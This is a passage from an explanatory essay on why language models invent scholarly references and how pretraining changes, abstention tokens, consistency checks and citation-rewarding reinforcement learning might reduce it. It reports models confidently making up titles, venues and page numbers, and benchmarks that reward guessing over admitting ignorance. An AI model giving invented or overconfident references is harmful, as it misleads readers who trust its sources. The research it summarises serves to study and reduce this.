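Such a model can still memorise the text, however. Limited-memory language models, which appeared in 2025, discourage this by changing the loss. In their training text, a request to a database comes just before a fact. For example, "In 2005, Fader, Hardie and Lee published" might be followed by a request for the title and then the title that the database returned. The loss counts the model's prediction of the request but not its prediction of the title, so memorising the title doesn't lower the loss.

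These designs behave differently when a work is missing. RETRO's search returns the nearest passages even if they are irrelevant. The model may then invent a reference from its parameters or combine parts of real references in those passages. A database that requires an exact match can return no record, and the developer can make the model stop there. If the database accepts approximate matches, it may return a similar paper instead. A request for papers on a topic gives no author or title to look up, so the database would also need a good subject index.

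### Bigger tables inside the model

Memory layers add a very large table of learned numbers to the model, which uses only a few entries for each token. DeepSeek's Engram, from 2026, uses the last few tokens to find the entries. Both designs increase how much the model can store, with a much smaller increase in computation.

An external memory table would help if a model has seen references often enough but can't hold them all. References would still have to be repeated in the training text, because training fills the table from that same text. Engram's lookup might help a model finish a title once it has started. For example, "RFM and CLV" is a rare phrase, and its table entry could help the model predict the words that follow. But a question about valuing customers doesn't contain that phrase, so the model would first have to recall the paper in some other way.

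The model also always retrieves some entry from the tables, with no indication that a work is missing. Each entry is a list of numbers that people can't read as a catalogue record. In these respects, the tables are more like ordinary parameters than a database.

### Removing names from pretraining

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) go further in *Knowledgeless Language Models* and try to stop the model from memorising any facts about named people, places, organisations and works. Before pretraining, a program replaces each name with a numbered label. "Fader, Hardie and Lee published 'RFM and CLV' in 2005" would become something like "Person 17, Person 42 and Person 8 published Work 3 in 2005". A name keeps its label throughout one document but gets a different one in the next, so the model can follow the text without learning who did what.

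When someone uses the model, the program replaces the names in the question and any supplied documents with labels, then puts the real names back into the answer. If an answer contained a label that matched nothing in the supplied text, the program would have no name to restore. A developer could use such labels to catch references that the model had made up.

Cohen's team trained matched pairs of models with up to 3 billion parameters on between 2.5 and 20 billion tokens, once with names and once without. These are results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens:

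| Test | With names | Without names |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from memory (LAMA) | 27.3% | 2.1% |
| Natural Questions, with search results | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA, with search results | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| Checking claims (FEVER), with search results | 79.6 | 84.2 |

The model without names could recall almost nothing, but it made better use of documents. Cohen and colleagues report relative gains of 20–25% with search results. That is about right for the two question sets, but the gain on FEVER was only 6%. The model also declined to answer more often (19% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 11%). When searching was optional, it searched more, and the share of its answers without support fell from 21.5% to 13.2%.

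This frees the space in the model that references would have taken, but without search the model couldn't recall any literature. The memory test counts only correct answers, so it doesn't distinguish an admission of ignorance from a made-up answer. Cohen's team also fine-tuned every model on each benchmark, so the results don't show how a base model would perform without fine-tuning. Developers would also have to train a model from scratch, because removing names only in continued pretraining had a much smaller effect. Average accuracy from memory fell from 34.1% to 28.5%, compared with 2.9% for a model that had never seen the names.

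The program that removes names would have trouble with references. It misses 10–13% of names, and Cohen and colleagues think these are mostly rare ones. It would therefore be most likely to miss little-known authors, so the model might still weakly memorize the names of the people whose work it has learned least about. The program also leaves years and other numbers in place.

### One paper with 20 citations

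Suppose a user asks about a narrow topic, and the best answer is a real paper that 20 others have cited.

Galactica's method depends on those 20 citations. Only about 8 million of the 48 million papers in its corpus had full text. If one-sixth of the citing papers also had full text, the model would see the title three or four times in each pass, or about 14 times during training. Each time, the title would follow a sentence about the topic, which is better practice for citing than seeing it in a bibliography. But 14 exposures is far fewer than the 100 at which small models stored about one bit per parameter.

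Active indexing and false examples don't depend on citations, because a developer can write as many exercises as needed from the abstract or the catalogue record. A database needs only one record. The table shows how each approach would cover the paper, and what would probably happen if the training text or memory didn't include it.

| Approach | How the model gets the reference | If the paper is missing | Tested on references? |
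|---|---|---|---|
| Citation markers (Galactica) | About 14 marked citations | Another title, real or invented | Yes, on titles and first authors |
| Active indexing (Cite Pretrain) | Exercises about the paper | Another real title, if the program allows only those | Yes, on titles |
| False examples (PretrainRL) | The true record next to the model's wrong guesses | Still a guess | No |
| Searchable database (RETRO, limited-memory models) | One record | A similar paper, an invention or "no record", depending on the design | Apparently not |
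| Memory layers and Engram | The same few mentions as in an ordinary model | Still a guess | Apparently not |
| Names removed (Knowledgeless models) | A document supplied with the question | Nothing to copy, and perhaps no answer | No |

Source-aware training is the same kind of method as active indexing, and it has no results on references either, because its tests used codes for invented biographies. Two other methods were tested on references, but neither covered a full entry with co-authors, journal and pages.

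For this paper, a database with exact records has the clearest advantage. It can store the page numbers as easily as the title, and adding a new paper doesn't require any training. It would still fail if the model searched for the wrong thing or miscopied what it found. Active indexing is the better choice for a model that must work without a database, but such a model can't cite a paper published after its training, and if it can write freely, it may invent one instead.

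## Would a model without post-training decline to cite what it does not know?

A model without post-training would probably not decline to cite what it does not know. It contains signals of whether it recognises a name, and its answers vary more when it is guessing, but ordinary pretraining does not train it to say when it does not know. When researchers changed the pretraining objective to make a model decline more often, it gave far fewer wrong answers to simple questions but also lost some right ones. They did not test it on references.

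### Why a base model keeps going

Suppose a base model has written the heading "References" and eleven real entries, and has learned of no other works on the subject. In its training text, such a list nearly always continues with another entry or ends, and authors hardly ever write in a bibliography that they have forgotten a title. The model may therefore start a twelfth entry, and once it has written some authors and a year, it has to supply a title.

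Pretraining also discourages a model from declining to give a title. If the model moved half of its probability from titles to "I can't remember", it would halve the probability of the title that actually comes next and add one bit to its loss. This is true even of a title it hasn't learned.

Learning more references is therefore different from declining to make them up. Suppose users ask for 100 works. One model has learned 90 of them and guesses the rest, while another has learned only 60 and declines the other 40. The first invents up to ten references and the second invents none. Some requests can't be met however much a model has learned, such as one for 30 papers on a subject that has only 12. OpenAI likewise argues that accuracy can't reach 100% because some questions have no answer, but that a model can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

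The lower bound on errors that Kalai and colleagues proved still holds when the training text includes many examples of "I don't know". Suppose a corpus has 100 million answers about birthdays, of which 20 million appear only once. A calibrated model must then get about 20% wrong. Adding 100 million "I don't know" answers lowers the minimum to 10% of all responses, but a model that matches this corpus abstains half the time, so about 20% of the birthdays it does give are still wrong.

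When a person writes "I don't know" in the training data, they are reporting their own ignorance, not the model's. A developer can't find out which references a model has failed to learn until most of pretraining is over, which is a good reason to teach it to abstain afterwards.

### Questioning a model about its own references

A model might still be able to recognise which references it had invented if asked. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, asked six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics. They counted a title as invented if a Bing search found no match. The share of invented titles ranged from 46.8% for GPT-4 to 76.7% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, though these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

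They then asked each model, in three separate sessions, who had written each title, and had the same model judge how much the lists overlapped. The names should stay the same if the model has learned the reference and vary if it is guessing. For comparison, they asked ten times whether the work existed, using three different wordings.

The measure of success was how often a real title scored higher than an invented one when one of each was picked at random. Guessing would give 50%. For GPT-4, the question about authors gave 88% and the best direct question gave 89%. Combining the methods worked best for every model, but no method worked well for the smaller Llama models.

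A model can also give consistent answers about a reference that doesn't exist. GPT-4 invented a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman all three times. They did write "Introduction to Operations Research", so GPT-4 had a stable answer. The check can also wrongly reject a real reference when a model has learned its title but not its authors.

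Agrawal and colleagues concluded that changing how a model generates text could reduce hallucination, and that it was less clear whether training had to change. Adam Kalai, one of those colleagues, later suggested with Vempala that changes to pretraining might be enough. Both could be right, since a model can store references poorly and still show signs of doubt about them. But all six models Agrawal and colleagues tested had been through post-training, so the results don't show what a base model could do.

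### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence about base models in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, to study Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

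Some features responded almost entirely to known names and others to unknown ones, across all four categories. One responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine". The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model, so the signals existed before post-training.

Google trained the chat version of Gemma 2 to refuse some questions it couldn't answer. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the base model's "unknown" feature in the smaller chat model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's parameters, it refused far fewer. Post-training seems to have taught the model to act on a signal that pretraining had already produced. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1.

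A model with this kind of signal may still answer untruthfully when asked whether it knows something. When asked if it was sure it knew a name, the smaller Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude. Claude declines to answer by default, and recognising a name suppresses that default. It declined when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up person. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude began to make things up when Anthropic's researchers added signals of familiarity.

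In one of Anthropic's examples, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. It declined when asked the same question about a less famous researcher. Claude seems to have recognised Karpathy's name strongly enough to answer, without having a suitable paper to offer.

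This could be a particular problem for references, because Yin's team found that invented ones tend to name unusually prolific researchers. A familiar author could keep a model from declining even when the title is unfamiliar. Similarly, a model may recognise a paper without having learned its page numbers. Ferrando's team didn't test references, and Anthropic's examples don't show when Claude learned to decline, because they come from a model that had already been post-trained.

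### An "I don't know" token

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, tried to build abstention into the pretraining objective. They added a new token that stands for "I don't know" and changed the target whenever the model's top prediction was wrong. The share of the target that moves to the new token is:

λ = ½ × (1 − p(right) / p(top))

Here p(right) is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, and p(top) is the highest probability it gives to any token. Suppose that after "RFM and CLV: Using" the model gives 10% to "iso-value" and 40% to "Customer", treating each as one token. Then λ is 0.375, so the training target is 62.5% on "iso-value" and 37.5% on "I don't know". If "iso-value" were already the top prediction, λ would be zero, and an extra term in the loss would push down the probability of the "I don't know" token.

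This method needs no labelled questions or answers. The researchers applied it while continuing to pretrain base models on ordinary text, using about 1 billion tokens for Mistral 7B. It is a change to pretraining by the definition in the first section.

Cohen and colleagues compared the result with simpler methods that left the base model unchanged and used a program to decide when to reject its answer. One method rejected answers whose first token had a low probability. Another sampled several answers and rejected them all if they differed too much. The table, calculated from their reported precision and recall, shows the outcomes per 100 questions from PopQA, which mostly covers obscure subjects.

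| Mistral 7B | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 35.5 | 64.5 | 0 |
| Program rejects improbable answers | 20.6 | 11.3 | 68.1 |
| Program rejects inconsistent answers | 20.4 | 9.3 | 70.3 |
| Trained with the new token | 20.5 | 5.7 | 73.8 |

The new token cut wrong answers by more than 90%, but the model also stopped giving 15 of its 35.5 right answers per 100 questions. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the token cut wrong answers from 48 to about 20 per 100, and right answers stayed at 52.

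The middle rows show that most of the benefit was available from an unmodified base model. Its probabilities and the variation in its answers already indicated when it was likely to be wrong, and a program could use that information without any post-training.

The method failed in the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, which lost much of their ability to predict text. Their initial probability for the new token was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss enormous. Cohen and colleagues suggest using the objective from the start of pretraining. However, nearly half of the target could go to "I don't know" at first, because a new model, unlike a good base model, is wrong about almost everything.

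References would be harder than trivia questions. The objective treats every missed prediction as a sign of ignorance, even where many words would be acceptable, as after "Fader, Hardie and Lee have also". The researchers propose limiting it to tokens that state facts, such as names. Longer text also creates more chances for a false alarm. If the model wrongly prefers "I don't know" at 1% of tokens, about 40% of real 50-token references will contain at least one false alarm. Cohen and colleagues ignored the new token when they tested the model on summaries, because it was so likely to appear somewhere in a longer text.

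Declining might work better one citation field at a time. A model could give the title and first author of the "Mega" paper and mark the venue and pages as unknown, instead of making them up, as GPT-4.1 did.

### Why tests reward guessing

A model that declined at the right moments would look worse on ordinary tests than one that guessed. Most tests count only correct answers, so "I don't know" earns the same zero as a mistake, and even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. In a 2025 OpenAI preprint, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth might give some.

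The Mistral experiment shows how scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing. Training with the new token lowered the PopQA score from 35.5 to 20.5. If a point were deducted for each wrong answer, the score would have risen from −29 to about 15. Kalai and colleagues note that developers use test scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so the incentive to guess could affect decisions about pretraining as well as post-training.

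They tested a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. The percentages below follow from the scores they report with and without a one-point penalty for errors.

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
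|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

Every model made far fewer mistakes, and every model lost accuracy. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject the remedy.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for a mistake. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a penalty of t / (1 − t) points makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. With a penalty of 3 points for an invented reference, a model should give only references that are more than 75% likely to be real. When the researchers stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check. They would have scored higher by never answering, so they were badly overconfident even after post-training.

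Tests of references can create the same incentive. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu and colleagues forbade an empty list, so a model that had learned nothing about a subject couldn't follow the instructions without inventing references. That is a reasonable way to measure what models make up when they have to give references, but training a model to do well on such a test would reward it for giving references even when an empty list would be honest.

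### What post-training has done for references

The drop from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini in Naser's audit may be partly due to training in restraint, but OpenAI changed much else between the two. Goyal's *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a 2026 student project at Stanford, provides a small controlled comparison. Goyal used reinforcement learning on a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

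The model answered questions about COVID-19 with references, and a program looked these up in Crossref and OpenAlex. The reward for each answer was:

reward = (real − 2 × invented) / total − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

An answer with no references scored −1. Goyal then tested the model on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each. The share of references that failed the check fell from 85.5% to 76.7% at the best point in training, and rose to 79.7% by the end of the longest run.

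Most of that improvement came from adding real references. Across the 160 answers, verified references rose from 168 to 287, while failed ones fell only from about 990 to 945. The training gave the model no new papers to study, so it probably made the model better at recalling works it had already stored. The model named the *New England Journal of Medicine* more often and cited landmark cancer trials. But on one niche question it drifted towards famous off-topic papers, because the reward didn't measure relevance.

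The model did not learn to decline. Its average reward peaked at −1.31, so it would have scored higher by citing nothing. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already shows, and the model presumably gave answers without references too rarely to learn from them. Rewarding abstention more and providing some examples of it might have had a much larger effect on the number of invented references.

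There are other reasons to be cautious about the result. Goyal trained the 8-billion-parameter model with a single random seed and picked the best point on the same 40 questions that produced the headline figure. In a separate test, the checking program wrongly rejected about 7.7% of real references. Goyal also cites Li and Ng's finding that post-training can increase hallucination when it uses reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning.

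### When confidence can't help

A developer could have the model cite only references above some level of confidence. This would exclude invented references that score lower than real ones, but no cut-off can separate real and invented references with the same score.

Guo and Li's proof implies that a model with too little capacity will produce such fakes under the usual loss. The invented operations research book is a possible example, since GPT-4 was as consistent about its authors as it could have been about a real book's. Post-training a model to decline when unsure has the same limit if that score is the model's only evidence.

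Better pretraining could help because a model that has stored more of each reference gives real works higher scores than similar fakes, so it can decline the fakes while rejecting fewer real ones. Gemma's refusals suggest that post-training can then build on signals the base model has already learned. This is the strongest reason to think that changes to pretraining would make post-training easier.

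Adding catalogue records could also make it harder for the model to decline in some cases. A few records might make an author's name familiar without teaching the model what that person wrote, and familiarity seems to have led Claude to answer the question about Karpathy. A developer who adds records would need to check whether the model declines more reliably when asked about authors it only partly knows, as well as whether it recalls more works.

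Without post-training, something else would have to stop a model from citing what it does not know. The new token could do this, as could a program that checks whether a base model's answers are consistent, or a database that returns "no record" before the model writes a reference. None of these has yet produced a base model that reliably declines to invent references, and developers would still want post-training for other reasons, such as teaching the model to follow instructions.

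Even if a model invented fewer references, the remaining false ones could be just as urgent a problem. Readers who find that half of a model's references are false will check them all, but many will stop checking if only one in 100 is false. Agrawal and colleagues warn that hallucination becomes a more pressing problem as models improve because people trust them more.
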